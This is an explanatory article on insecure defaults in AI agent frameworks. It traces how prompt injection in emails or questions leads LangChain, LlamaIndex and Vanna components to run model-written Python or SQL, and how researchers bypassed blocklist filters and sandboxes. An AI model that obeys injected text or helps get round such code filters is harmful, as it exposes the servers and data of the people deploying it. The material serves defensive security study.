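# Secure defaults in AI agent frameworks and the spread of injection vulnerabilities

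## What an agent framework does and what its defaults decide

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, stored data and other services, and runs the loop that turns the model's output into actions. Some frameworks, such as LangChain, are code libraries, and others, such as Langflow, are visual builders where users draw the application as a diagram of linked boxes. Maintainers are the people or companies who write and release a framework, and developers are the people who build or deploy applications with it. A default is what the framework does unless the developer chooses otherwise. Defaults matter for security because agents read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, and the framework's settings determine whether that text can run as code on the developer's server.

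### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a database or send an email on its own, so frameworks add those abilities through tool calls. The developer describes each available function, and the framework includes the descriptions in the model's input. When the model's output contains a function's name and arguments in an agreed format, the framework runs the function, appends the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, or until the loop reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

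Retrieval and memory add text to the model's input, called the prompt. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and copies in passages relevant to the task. Memory is whatever the framework keeps between rounds of the loop or between sessions, such as the conversation so far or a half-finished task. The model retains nothing from one run to the next, so the framework builds the whole prompt again each time.

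### A supplier's email, step by step

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to handle its purchasing inbox. A supplier writes that order 4471 will arrive a week late and asks whether the wholesaler still wants it. The agent has to read the email, look up the order in the company database, save its progress while a manager decides, and reply. The framework's code determines how to treat outside input at six points in this process.

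Two of these points come before the email arrives. When the agent starts, the framework loads its tools, including the mail connector, which comes from a third party. The framework may load any tool the configuration names, or only tools the developer has approved. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for linking AI applications to tools and data. A third-party tool comes with its own code and its own description, which goes into the prompt. The framework then opens a network port so the mail server can send notice of new messages. The framework may accept requests only from the same machine or from any machine that can reach the port, and it may or may not require a password.

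When the supplier's email arrives, the framework combines its text with the developer's instructions and sends both to the model as a single block of text. Labels can mark which part came from the supplier, but models do not reliably follow the labels.

The model outputs a tool call to look up an order, with 4471 as the argument. The framework can pass that argument straight to the function, or first check that it is a whole number. The function then builds a database query. It can paste the argument into the query text, or send it separately from the query text so that the database never reads it as part of the query. Some frameworks let the model write the entire query, so there is no fixed query to keep the argument separate from.

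The manager is at lunch, so the framework saves the state of the task (the conversation, the order record, a draft reply) and reloads it in the afternoon. The framework can store the state as plain text and numbers, or in a format that it turns back into program objects on loading. Turning stored data back into objects is called deserialization, and with some formats it can run code. Once the manager approves, the framework sends the reply through another tool call, using an address and text that the model produced.

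### How a prompt injection becomes an ordinary injection

Untrusted input is any text or data that an outsider can influence. The supplier's email qualifies, and the order record does too if it has a notes field that suppliers fill in through a web portal. The model's output also qualifies once the prompt has included either of them. Developers can easily miss this because the output comes from inside their own application. A sink is a function where input takes effect, such as a code interpreter, a shell, a database query or an object loader.

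An injection vulnerability is a flaw that lets input meant as data act as code, a query, a command or a trusted object. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalog of flaw types run by the US non-profit MITRE, lists the general class for injection as CWE-74, *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Output Used by a Downstream Component*. It covers products that build a command or record from outside input without neutralizing the elements that change how the next component interprets it. If the wholesaler's lookup function pastes its argument into the query, and the argument contains more than an order number, the database may carry out the extra part.

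Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. The supplier's email, or an email from someone posing as the supplier, might contain a paragraph meant for the model rather than the purchasing staff. The harm depends on what the model's output can reach. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the weakness class for prompts that mix outside data with developer instructions, lists consequences ranging from unwanted output to remote code execution. Remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's machine, is possible if the application connects the model's output to a code interpreter.

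Two of MITRE's examples show the difference. In the first, the developer of a small LangChain agent has put a secret token in its instructions, and a user gets the agent to reveal it. This leak needs no sink, because the secret is in the reply. The second is a library that writes database queries from plain-language questions and charts the results. Prompt injection could make it run arbitrary Python code in place of the charting code. The outsider's text changed what the model wrote, and the flaw became an ordinary code injection when the library ran that output as though the developer had written it.

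In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a model can take part in such a chain. The model may write the code, query or command that a sink runs, as when a framework lets it compose the order lookup. It may select a tool or fill in the tool's arguments, such as the order number. Or it may produce output that later code displays, parses or evaluates unsafely, for example by showing the draft reply to the manager as a live web page. Of the 41 vulnerabilities they confirmed as depending on a model, 20 involved generated code or expressions that the application executed.

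A framework has more control over the sink than over the model. If the lookup function accepts only whole numbers, it rejects a doctored order number that contains anything else, whatever the email said. MITRE's companion class for the missing check, CWE-1426, covers products that do not adequately validate the output of a generative AI component.

### Defaults, insecure defaults and opt-in flags

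Each choice in the email example has an outcome even if the developer never thinks about it. If a framework stops the agent loop after, say, 25 rounds when the developer sets no limit, then 25 is the default.

An insecure default leaves an application exposed unless the developer acts. Filament, a toolkit for building website administration pages, is a small example from outside AI. Its initial setting put files on a public disk. According to the maintainers' explanation in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing, this let newcomers preview uploaded files without first setting up cloud storage. But Filament's export feature used storage too, and exports often contain data that should stay private. The maintainers noted that many deployed applications already used a secure disk, but accepted that the default raised a security concern under MITRE's *CWE-1188*, the weakness class for insecure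 defaults.

An opt-in flag keeps a dangerous function off until the developer turns it on. Suppose the wholesaler's framework includes a tool that runs Python code written by the model. The framework could keep that tool disabled until the developer adds a line to the configuration permitting code execution. This means someone has to choose the risk explicitly, and a reviewer can later find the line. The flag doesn't make the code safe or limit what the tool can do once enabled, and its benefits are small if every tutorial begins by telling developers to set it.

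### What the public records contain

Much of the evidence about framework flaws comes from records that exist mainly to help security teams decide what to patch.

A CVE is the basic public identifier for a single disclosed vulnerability. A published CVE record needs only the identifier, a prose description and at least one public reference, according to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Software vendors and open-source projects are among the organizations that assign the identifiers, so maintainers sometimes write the records for flaws in their own software.

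CVE counts are a poor guide to how insecure software has become. The 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), more than the 96,000 forecast for the whole year in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026), which attributes the growth to AI-assisted research. A rise in CVEs for agent frameworks over the same period may therefore reflect more searching as well as more flaws.

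The volume of CVE submissions has also reduced the information in the records. The US standards institute NIST previously aimed to add severity scores and lists of affected products to every CVE through its National Vulnerability Database. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April NIST (2026) limited this work to CVEs that meet priority criteria. It also stopped routinely adding its own score when the submitter had supplied one.

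Those scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, with 9.0 and above rated critical in current versions. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score, the only part that NIST provides, describes the flaw but not where the software runs. An injection flaw in the wholesaler's framework has the same base score on a laptop full of test data as on a public server with the real order book. When a maintainer withholds details, NIST assumes the worst case, so a flaw can score 10.0 because little about it is public.

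A CWE number identifies a type of flaw, while a CVE identifies one flaw in one product, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* glossary entry explains. When the flaw is in an agent, the type chosen often hides the model's part in it. The index on CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page listed only 29 vulnerabilities under the prompt-injection class in November 2026. Yet Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found prompt injection in 18 of the 100 advisories they sampled and classified by hand. Both figures can be right, because someone who sees an application running an outsider's Python code has good reason to file the flaw as code injection. MITRE also warns in its notes that a different class may fit when the prompt drew on a third-party source that the application should not have trusted, as with the supplier's email.

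An advisory is a published notice of a vulnerability, its affected versions and its fix. The GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues studied give the package, version range, severity rating, weakness class, description and any CVE number, but have no field for whether a model was involved. Ma and colleagues faced the same gap, so five researchers reviewed 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source AI components by hand. They found only 41 in which exploitation required a model. They excluded cases with too little evidence, so 41 is a conservative count, but most of the recorded flaws evidently needed no model. For example, an attacker who can reach an open port does not need to manipulate a model. The structured fields also don't show whether a flaw was open by default, so a reader has to look for that in the description, which may not mention it.

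CISA's catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) lists a flaw only if it has a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update. Attempted attacks count as exploitation, even against decoy systems, but scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing a working demonstration do not. An entry is therefore good evidence that someone tried to use the flaw, but little evidence of how many victims there were. Absence from the catalog proves even less, because an insecure default that never received a CVE cannot appear there.

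US policy has moved away from relying on severity scores alone. In June, CISA (2026) directed federal agencies to prioritize patches based on the affected system's exposure, the vulnerability's KEV status, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and the exploit's technical impact. In September, CISA (2026) announced the end of its weekly severity-based bulletin. Exposure depends partly on how the developer deployed the software and partly on whether the framework accepts outside connections by default.

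### Maintainers, developers and responsibility

Suppose an outsider's email made the wholesaler's agent reveal what every supplier charges. Either the maintainer or the developer could have prevented the leak. The maintainer wrote a lookup function that passed model output to the database unchecked. The developer gave that function an account that could read every table and connected the agent to an inbox that anyone can write to.

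According to MITRE, product makers choose open defaults so that newcomers can start work at once, "under the assumption that the administrator can (or should) change the default value". Much of the disagreement about agent frameworks is over whether developers should be responsible for making that change. A developer who can change a setting may not know it exists. Maintainers make the serious counterargument that a tool for running code has to run code, and that only the developer knows whether its input will come from a colleague or a stranger.

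Injection vulnerabilities in agent applications could have come mainly from the design of the frameworks or from developers' lack of skill. If one default exposed many unrelated developers in the same way, lack of skill is a weak explanation. Developers are more likely to be at fault where they switched on a function that the documentation had warned them about. Counting exposed applications is not enough to distinguish these explanations without a record of what each developer had changed.

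## How web frameworks took over the handling of untrusted input

Web developers had the same argument over who is responsible for handling untrusted input years before agents existed. In the early 2000s, most web applications built their database queries and pages by joining pieces of text, and developers had to remember to make each outside value safe. Over the following decade, framework maintainers moved much of this work into the frameworks. They often met resistance, because a safer default can break applications that depend on the old one.

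### SQL injection and parameterized queries

Most web applications keep their records in a database and retrieve them with SQL, the standard query language. Suppose the wholesaler has a website where suppliers look up their orders by number. If the site pastes the number into a query and sends the database a single string, someone who enters a fragment of SQL instead may get back everyone's orders. A carelessly written lookup function in the purchasing agent has the same weakness. Security researchers had publicly described this flaw, called SQL injection, by the end of 1998.

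Rejecting suspicious input works for order numbers, which contain only digits, but it works badly for names. A surname field has to accept O'Brien, and SQL uses the apostrophe to mark where a piece of text ends. Developers can escape the apostrophe by adding a character that makes the database treat it as ordinary text, but they need to do this in every query that includes a name.

A parameterized query makes escaping unnecessary by putting a placeholder in the query text and sending the value separately. The database parses the query before it uses the value, so an apostrophe in the value cannot end a quoted string. This protection depends on the database keeping the query and the value separate, and a language model does not reliably separate instructions from data in a prompt. Placeholders also work only for values, so if suppliers can choose which column to sort by, the developer needs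 another safeguard, such as a list of permitted columns.

Developers who had used parameterized queries for years could still write vulnerable code, because the same functions also accepted queries already assembled as strings. Google (2024) traces SQL injection to this design, which leaves each developer to ensure that every fragment of every query is trustworthy. Many web frameworks responded by generating the queries themselves. Their object-relational mappers let developers work with database records such as orders and suppliers as program objects, and turn each operation into a safe query. Ruby on Rails had protection against SQL injection from the beginning, according to Help Net Security's *Rails 3.0 comes with XSS protection*. Developers could still write SQL by hand, and some did when a query was slow or hard to express through the mapper.

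### Cross-site scripting and automatic escaping

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a similar flaw in web pages. A page's HTML can contain both text that the browser displays and scripts that it runs. If the wholesaler's website copies a supplier's order notes into a page unchanged, a script hidden in the notes runs when the purchasing manager opens the order. The browser treats the script as part of the wholesaler's site, so the script can read or change whatever the manager can.

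Escaping works here too. The application replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes, which the browser displays as the original characters. Django, a web framework for Python, had a filter for this, and Rails had a helper function, `h`, but developers had to apply them to each value separately. Django's *AutoEscaping proposal* pointed out that the filter was easy to forget and that a single omission left an application vulnerable. It proposed escaping every variable in a page template unless the developer specified otherwise.

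Django developers had been discussing escaping by default since June 2006, when Simon Willison wrote in *Proposal* (2006) that it would be ideal but would cause serious compatibility problems. Some existing templates already escaped their values, and escaping them again would fill pages with visible codes. Others produced plain-text emails, which need no escaping. Python programmers also tend to prefer explicit behavior to implicit behavior. In August 2007, one developer in the mailing-list thread *Autoescaping* (2007) was still only roughly neutral about the feature, provided it stayed off by default.

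Django's maintainers turned on automatic escaping on November 14, 2007, despite objections. They wanted to do it before version 1.0 because such a disruptive change would have been harder to justify afterward. The proposal addressed the practical objections. Functions that produce HTML could mark their output as already escaped, which prevented double escaping, and developers could switch escaping off for a block of a template. The release notes for Django 1.0, released in September 2008, list automatic escaping as a protection against XSS.

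Rails took longer to escape HTML automatically. Willison asked on his weblog in December 2007 why it did not. The Rails developer Michael Koziarski made the change in October 2009 (*XSS Protection by Default in Rails 3.0*, 2009), and version 3.0 was released in August 2010. Katz explains in *SafeBuffers and Rails 3.0* (2010) that the main difficulty was escaping a visitor's text without also escaping the developer's own HTML. Rails now assembled each page in a special type of string, escaping any text it added unless that text was marked "safe". It kept the old `h` helper, now almost redundant, so that existing templates would keep working. Developers who wanted unescaped output had to call `raw`, which reviewers could search for.

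Automatic HTML escaping is not enough when an application inserts a value inside a script, and Malcolm Tredinnick, who wrote Django's implementation, called robust escaping for JavaScript "the impossible" in the 2007 thread. Not every template library followed Django in escaping values by default. Jinja2, which Willison described as almost a drop-in replacement for Django's template language, came out in July 2008 with escaping turned off.

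### Three defaults that maintainers reversed

PHP, the language behind many early websites, had a setting called `register_globals` that turned each value in a web request into a program variable of the same name. This saved typing, but it let visitors set variables that developers had not meant to expose. For example, a script might set a variable to mark a visitor as an administrator after checking a password, without first setting it to false. A visitor could then gain administrator access without the password by including that variable in the request. Developers could prevent this by giving every variable a starting value. Rather than rely on every developer to do this, PHP's maintainers turned the setting off by default in version 4.2.0, in April 2002. Many applications stopped working, and some hosting companies switched it back on for their customers. The maintainers removed the setting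 in version 5.4, in March 2012.

That same month, Rails also had a public failure. Rails let developers update a database record by copying the fields of a submitted form into it, a technique called mass assignment. By default, it copied any field in the request, including fields the developer had left off the form. On the wholesaler's site, a form for changing a supplier's phone number might also have accepted a new credit limit. Developers could list the permitted fields, but Rails did not require them to.

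Egor Homakov, a developer who had urged the Rails maintainers to change this, found the flaw in GitHub, a code-hosting site built with Rails. He used it to attach his own access key to the Rails project's account and add a file to the Rails code. GitHub's engineers were experienced Rails users, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain the mistake. Within weeks, Rails 3.2.3 required a list of permitted fields in new applications, but existing applications kept their old configuration. Rails 4.0, released in June 2013, moved the check to the code that receives requests and raised an error when a developer tried to copy in fields without approving them.

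The database MongoDB did not require a password by default, and its early releases accepted connections from any network address. This was convenient for working on a laptop but left data exposed on a cloud server. In 2014, MongoDB's main Linux packages began accepting connections only from the same machine, but many older or differently installed copies remained open. In January 2017, criminals wiped tens of thousands of exposed databases and left ransom notes. At the end of that year, MongoDB 3.6 made local-only connections the default in every build. This protected people who kept the default settings, but MongoDB still did not require a password, so people who opened the database to the network and forgot to add one were still exposed.

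### Studies of tools and developers

The GitHub case shows that good developers can introduce a vulnerability by relying on a bad default, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers need to compare developers of similar skill who use different tools.

Finifter and Wagner (2011), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, compared nine versions of the same web application. Professional teams of three had each built a small social website from the same specification in 30 hours for a programming contest. Three teams used Java, three Perl and three PHP, and each chose its own frameworks. The programmers' average experience was similar across languages, from 7.1 years in the Java teams to 9.8 in the PHP teams. Finifter reviewed the code by hand, and the pair also ran an automated scanner. They found 91 vulnerabilities, with at least four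 in every application and 33 in the worst.

They sorted each framework's protections by how much work they left to the developer:

| Level | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Always on | Nothing, and the protection lasts as long as the application uses the framework |
| Opt-out | Nothing, but the developer can disable the protection |
| Opt-in | Enable the protection once for the whole application |
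| Manual | Call a protective function every time it is needed |

Manual protection worked poorly. For 37 of the 91 vulnerabilities, the team's framework had a manual function that would have prevented the flaw. In 30 cases, the team had used the available protection correctly elsewhere in the same application. Those developers knew how to use the function but missed a place, so training is unlikely to eliminate this kind of mistake.

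Automatic protection worked better for sessions, the mechanism that keeps a visitor logged in from page to page. All seven teams with opt-in or opt-out protection had secure sessions, and the two teams with no framework support did not. Four teams had opt-in support for storing passwords securely, but none used it. Finifter and Wagner class opt-in support as automatic, so this result is hard to reconcile with their count of only two vulnerabilities in which developers ignored available automatic protection. The password result at least suggests that a protection developers must switch on can fail for much the same reason as a manual one.

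Finifter and Wagner could not test the most famous reforms, automatic protection against XSS and SQL injection, because almost none of the teams' frameworks had them. Their study was also small. They ran 19 statistical tests and got three significant results, when chance alone would produce about one. They describe even their strongest findings as suggestive.

*An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) used a much larger sample and described a clear case of an insecure default. AES, a standard encryption method, encrypts data in fixed-size blocks, and a separate setting, the mode, controls how it handles a message of many blocks. In ECB mode, identical blocks produce identical output, so an observer can see where a message repeats. Android used ECB when a developer asked for AES without naming a mode.

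Egele and colleagues ran an automated checker on 11,748 apps that used encryption, collected from Google's app store in 2012. It found at least one of six common mistakes in 88% of them. In 5,656 apps, the developer named no mode and got ECB by default. Another 2,000 explicitly asked for ECB. The default accounted for about three-quarters of the ECB cases and affected nearly half of all the apps. Some of those developers might have chosen badly if the library had made them choose a mode, but it is hard to believe that thousands would have picked ECB.

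Other mistakes in the same apps had little to do with defaults. Developers had written a fixed encryption key into 3,644 apps, where anyone who downloaded the app could extract it. Another 1,932 apps used a fixed starting value in a different mode, although the library would have generated a random one by default. Google's advertising library, AdMob, kept the random value but undermined it by using a fixed key. Over two years, the developer of one password manager replaced ECB with a mode that used a fixed starting value, then replaced that value with one from an unsuitable random number generator. A better default would have prevented the first mistake and perhaps the others, but the developer also lacked expertise.

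Controlled experiments can better isolate a tool's effect, because researchers choose which tool each person uses. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave Python developers short encryption tasks and randomly assigned them one of five libraries. Three of the libraries, `cryptography.io`, Keyczar and PyNaCl, were designed to reduce the number of decisions developers had to make, while PyCrypto, the most popular library, was not.

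On tasks with a single shared key, the odds that a working solution was secure were roughly 11 to 25 times as high with the three simplified libraries as with PyCrypto. Experience with Python made no detectable difference to security. A background in security appeared to help, but the effect was not statistically significant. The `cryptography.io` library has two layers, a simple one and a low-level one named "hazmat" as a warning. Its advantage largely disappeared on tasks that used separate public and private keys. Acar and colleagues suspect this was because only the low-level layer supported those tasks.

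Solutions written with Keyczar, a simple library, had the highest odds of being secure, but its documentation was so weak that participants produced only 23 working solutions with it, 18 of them secure. Across all five libraries, about 20% of working solutions were insecure even though their developers believed they were secure.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a default, since the libraries also differed in documentation and features. Dropout is a bigger problem. Only 256 of the 1,571 people who agreed to take part gave usable results, and people with the harder libraries were more likely to quit, so those who finished with Keyczar may have been better developers than those who finished with PyCrypto.

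Brun, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, tested how well developers understood library functions, some of which had blindspots, or hidden pitfalls that can lead a developer to introduce a vulnerability. The study covered 129 developers and 22 Python interfaces, repeating an earlier experiment with 109 developers and 24 Java interfaces. In both languages, developers were significantly worse at reasoning about the interfaces with blindspots. This supports the view that a tool's design can cause mistakes, although understanding a function is not the same as writing a secure application with it.

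### How Google blocked unsafe functions

In 2013 Google began redesigning the query functions for its main databases so that code passing them an ordinary string will not compile. Developers must instead supply a special type of query, which they can assemble only from trusted text, such as text written into the program itself. Values from visitors go in separately as parameters. The older, riskier functions still exist, but Google's build system blocks them in any code that security experts have not approved.

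Kern argues in *Safe Coding* (2025) that this was necessary because training developers and hunting for bugs had not reduced the flaws enough. He reports that the hundreds of applications using the new database functions have had no reported SQL injection vulnerabilities in more than a decade. Google's web frameworks apply similar restrictions to HTML, and hundreds of complex applications built on them have together averaged less than one XSS report a year. According to Google, XSS vulnerabilities fell by 90% over ten years in its core products, many of which it had to convert after launch.

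These figures come from Google itself, count only discovered vulnerabilities, and have no comparison group. Google also added browser-level protections against XSS over the same period, so the frameworks can't account for all of the improvement. Still, a gradual improvement in skill would be unlikely to reduce SQL injection to zero across hundreds of applications, and most of the developers were not security experts.

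Other maintainers would struggle to copy the whole arrangement. Google keeps most of its code in one shared repository, where a small team can maintain the safe functions and review each exception. The maintainers of Django or Rails can change their framework, but they cannot stop other people's applications from compiling. Kern also assumes that developers mean well, and acknowledges that a determined one could get around the restriction on queries.

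### Flaws that remained

XSS and SQL injection persist outside Google. Google notes that they ranked second and third in MITRE's 2023 list of stubborn weaknesses, more than a decade after Django and Rails made escaping automatic. Plenty of software does not use a framework with these protections, and developers who do use one can bypass the protections with a handwritten query or a call to `raw`.

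Broken access control, in which an application lets users see or change things they should not, is harder to prevent with a default. If one supplier enters another supplier's order number on the wholesaler's website, a parameterized query will retrieve the order without any injection, and automatic escaping will correctly display it to the wrong supplier. Finifter and Wagner found that four of the nine applications they examined each had one or two flaws that let users bypass login or permission checks, and they knew of no framework that automatically prevented the permission flaws.

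A surname should never run as SQL, so a framework can enforce that rule for every application. Access rules, such as who may read a particular order at a wholesaler, depend on the business. A framework can block access until the developer writes a rule, but it cannot check whether the rule is right.

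## Model output run as code or as a database query

Google spent years restricting functions that run queries assembled from strings. Agent frameworks instead added functions that run whatever text a model produces. Some ask the model for a Python program, run it and return the result. Others ask for a database query. These functions were appealing in 2023 because models often got arithmetic wrong and had no access to a company's records. But they also gave anyone who could influence the prompt a chance to run code on the server.

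### How a question becomes a program

Suppose the wholesaler sets up a web page where managers can ask about orders in plain English. A manager asks which suppliers were late most often in spring. The framework puts the question into a fixed template, which describes the available data and tells the model to reply only with Python code. The framework then extracts the code from the model's reply and passes it to `exec` or `eval`, built-in functions that run a string as Python. The manager sees the result, often after a second run of the model turns it into a sentence.

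The code runs inside the wholesaler's application with the permissions of the account that started the application, so the manager's permissions do not limit what the code can do. It can read the application's files, open network connections from inside the company and copy secrets, such as the key the application uses to pay for the model.

If the model writes a database query instead, the possible damage depends on the permissions of the database account that runs it. An account that can only read the orders table cannot delete it, whatever the model writes. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* recommends giving each call the lowest privileges of anyone who contributed to the prompt. If a supplier's email is in the prompt, the query should have access only to data that the supplier is allowed to see.

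### LangChain's math chains

LLMMathChain, one of LangChain's ready-made sequences of steps (called chains), answered math problems by having the model write Python and then running it. The prompt template called for a calculation, but the chain did not check that the model had returned one. NVIDIA showed that a user could get the model to output other code, which the chain then ran. An application was vulnerable if it used the chain and let outsiders type into it, even if the developer had misconfigured nothing.

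Someone reported the problem on LangChain's public GitHub page on January 30, 2023, and two more reports followed in February. LangChain did not fix it right away, so NVIDIA requested a CVE at the end of March. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) covers versions through 0.0.131, and by version 0.0.141 LangChain had blocked the exploit that NVIDIA found. Later versions of the chain evaluate the model's answer with numexpr, an arithmetic library, instead of a full Python interpreter.

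PALChain applied the same idea more broadly. It is named after program-aided language models, a technique in which the model solves a word problem by writing a program. GitLab's *CVE-2023-38896* (2023) describes how two of the chain's built-in setups allowed arbitrary code execution in LangChain versions before 0.0.236. CVE-2023-36258 covers the same weakness.

LangChain kept the interpreter and added a check on the code. The check had one setting for import statements, which load other Python modules, and another for functions that run commands. According to a 2024 analysis by Palo Alto Networks, when command execution was turned off, the check rejected any program that called one of four listed functions. One of the four, `execfile`, did not exist in the versions of Python that LangChain supported. Palo Alto Networks researchers got past both settings with a built-in function that was not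 on the list.

They reported the flaw to LangChain on September 1, 2023. The next day, LangChain put a warning on the package's download page, and it later lengthened the list. OSV's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) identifies the flaw as a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-36258. The longer list also failed, and Safety's *langchain-experimental* page lists CVE-2024-27444 as a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-44467.

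The same page lists CVE-2024-46946, a critical flaw in a newer chain for symbolic math. The chain passed untrusted input to a function in the math library SymPy, and that function used `eval` internally. A reviewer of LangChain's own code could easily miss the `eval` call because it was now in SymPy.

### Data frames, SQL and charts

PandasQueryEngine, a component of LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data, runs code from the model to answer questions about data frames (tables that a program holds in memory, usually with the Python library pandas). In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) found that it ran this code without checking it, a flaw recorded as CVE-2023-39662. LlamaIndex added restrictions, which the researchers later bypassed using a third-party library.

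Text-to-SQL components work the same way, except that the model's output runs in a database instead of an interpreter. LangChain's SQLDatabaseChain wrote a query from a plain-language question and ran it. In April 2023, NVIDIA told LangChain that a user could make the chain run a different query, a vulnerability later recorded as CVE-2023-32785. A CVE record from January 2024 describes the same problem in LlamaIndex's text-to-SQL engines, through version 0.9.34. In the record's example, a user deletes a table of student records by asking in English.

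SQLDatabaseChain has a second identifier, CVE-2023-36189. Security engineer Mori reports in *LLM Framework Vulns Exposed* that LangChain responded by deleting the relevant code, rewording the chain's prompt to encourage safer SQL, and rejecting queries that modify data. Rewording the prompt is weak protection because the outsider's text goes into the same prompt. Rejecting modifications is better, but it doesn't protect confidentiality, since a read-only query can still show one supplier what another charges.

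Vanna is a Python library for querying databases in natural language. Researchers at the security company JFrog expected to find SQL injection in it, but *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes a more serious flaw in its charting feature. After running a query, Vanna prompts the model to write Python code that plots the results, then passes that code to `exec`. Charting was on by default, so a developer who wanted only a SQL tool also got one that ran Python written by the model, unless they turned charts off.

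The charting prompt included the user's question and the generated query, so someone who controlled the question could also influence the Python code. JFrog's finding was assigned CVE-2024-5565. Tong Liu, lead author of the study that covered LlamaIndex, found the flaw independently, and his report became CVE-2024-5826. Vanna's maintainer responded to JFrog by publishing a guide to hardening deployments.

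### The LLMSmith study

Liu and his colleagues built a tool, LLMSmith, to look for this pattern in many frameworks. It starts from functions that execute code, such as `exec`, and works backward through a framework's source code to find the public functions that can reach them. It does not trace data along these paths, so the researchers checked each path by hand.

LLMSmith examined 11 Python frameworks and found 51 paths, 44 of which could lead to arbitrary code execution. The paths corresponded to 20 vulnerabilities in 10 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed outsiders to read and write files. An outsider could trigger 17 through a prompt. The other three involved loading a malicious file or sending a request directly to the framework, such as one to a code-checking endpoint in Langflow. Maintainers confirmed 17 of the 20 vulnerabilities, and the findings received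 13 CVEs.

To see whether the flaws mattered in practice, Liu and colleagues tested 51 deployed web applications. They found 24 by searching GitHub for code that called one of six vulnerable functions in LangChain, LlamaIndex or PandasAI, a library for asking questions about data frames. They found the other 27 mostly by searching app directories for keywords such as "data analysis", and at first had no access to their source code. Each test began with harmless requests. Some applications gave plausible answers without running any code, so the tests also included calculations that a model could not do without it.

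| | Source code available | Source code not available | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications tested | 24 | 27 | 51 |
| Successfully attacked | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Outsider gained lasting control of the server | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Outsider gained full administrator rights | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Sixteen of the 17 attacks ended in code execution and one in SQL injection. In seven of the 16, the researchers needed no special technique to get past the model's instructions or the framework's restrictions. They gained administrator rights through four applications, but two of these were already running with those rights, which is a deployment mistake rather than a framework flaw.

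The researchers looked for applications likely to have the flaw, so the one-in-three success rate is not an estimate for AI applications in general. It also understates the problem among working applications, since 13 of the 51 were broken. The more telling result is that 14 of the 24 applications known to use the vulnerable functions were exploitable. Liu and colleagues blame a lack of security awareness among application developers, and only two of the 51 applications had visible protection against hostile code. But the version of LangChain they examined, 0.0.232, ran the model's code as soon as a developer used one of its data-frame agents, so developers had no safe default to rely on. They could have built their own isolation or kept the page private, but most evidently did neither.

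### Filters, sandboxes and removal

LangChain's lists of forbidden functions failed because Python offers many ways to reach the same function, and an attacker needs only one that the maintainers missed. A program can build a function's name while it runs, so the forbidden name never has to appear in the code. Python objects also hold references to other parts of the running program, and code can follow them from a harmless value to a dangerous function.

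PandasAI had a stricter filter than LangChain, limiting both the words in the code and the environment where it ran, but Liu and colleagues still escaped it. PandasAI's long prompt template also unintentionally blocked some attacks, apparently because the attacker's short text carried less weight in it, but rewording the attacks made them work. Filtering prompts is harder than filtering code, since very different requests can produce the same program.

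A list of permitted operations is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because anything the maintainers forget stays blocked. But it also limits what the component can do, which is a serious drawback for a tool that has to answer any question about a table.

Isolation allows the model's code more freedom because the framework runs it where it can do little harm. Auto-GPT, an early agent program, was the only one of the 11 frameworks in which LLMSmith found no vulnerability, because it ran generated code in a container, a separate environment without normal access to the host computer. The two protected web applications ran the code in the user's browser, where a malicious request mainly endangers the person who made it.

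Both methods have drawbacks. Containers made Auto-GPT slower, and browser-based Python takes time to load and supports fewer libraries. The data to be analyzed also has to be inside the sandbox, so hostile code can still read it. Sandboxes have flaws too. An earlier one in Auto-GPT, CVE-2023-37273, let an outsider escape the container by overwriting its configuration file.

Removing the interpreter is better still where the task allows it. A calculator needs only arithmetic, not all of Python. In a charting feature, the model could choose a chart type and two columns, and code written by the maintainer could draw the chart. The model could still choose the wrong columns, but it could not read the server's files.

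### The experimental package and the opt-in flags

On July 31, 2023, LangChain (2023) announced a separate package called `langchain_experimental`, into which it moved every component that had received a CVE. The maintainers explained that the library began as highly experimental and included these components because they were at the edge of what was possible. As the library matured, the maintainers wanted to separate the uses that carried security concerns.

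After the move, new projects no longer got PALChain or SQLDatabaseChain by default when they installed LangChain. Developers who wanted them had to install a package with "experimental" in its name. The move did not make the components safer, and CVE-2023-44467 and CVE-2024-27444 both affected PALChain afterward. On the package page for a December 2025 release, LangChain (2025) still warns that parts of the code may be dangerous outside a sandbox and tells developers to consult their security team before using it in production. LlamaIndex later moved its PandasQueryEngine into an experimental package too.

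In 2024, LangChain also began to require explicit permission for some dangerous functions. The developer gives it by setting a flag to `True` in the code:

| Flag | What it controls | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| `allow_dangerous_code` | Agents that run the model's Python to answer questions about data frames and CSV files | LangChain raises an error and does not create the agent |
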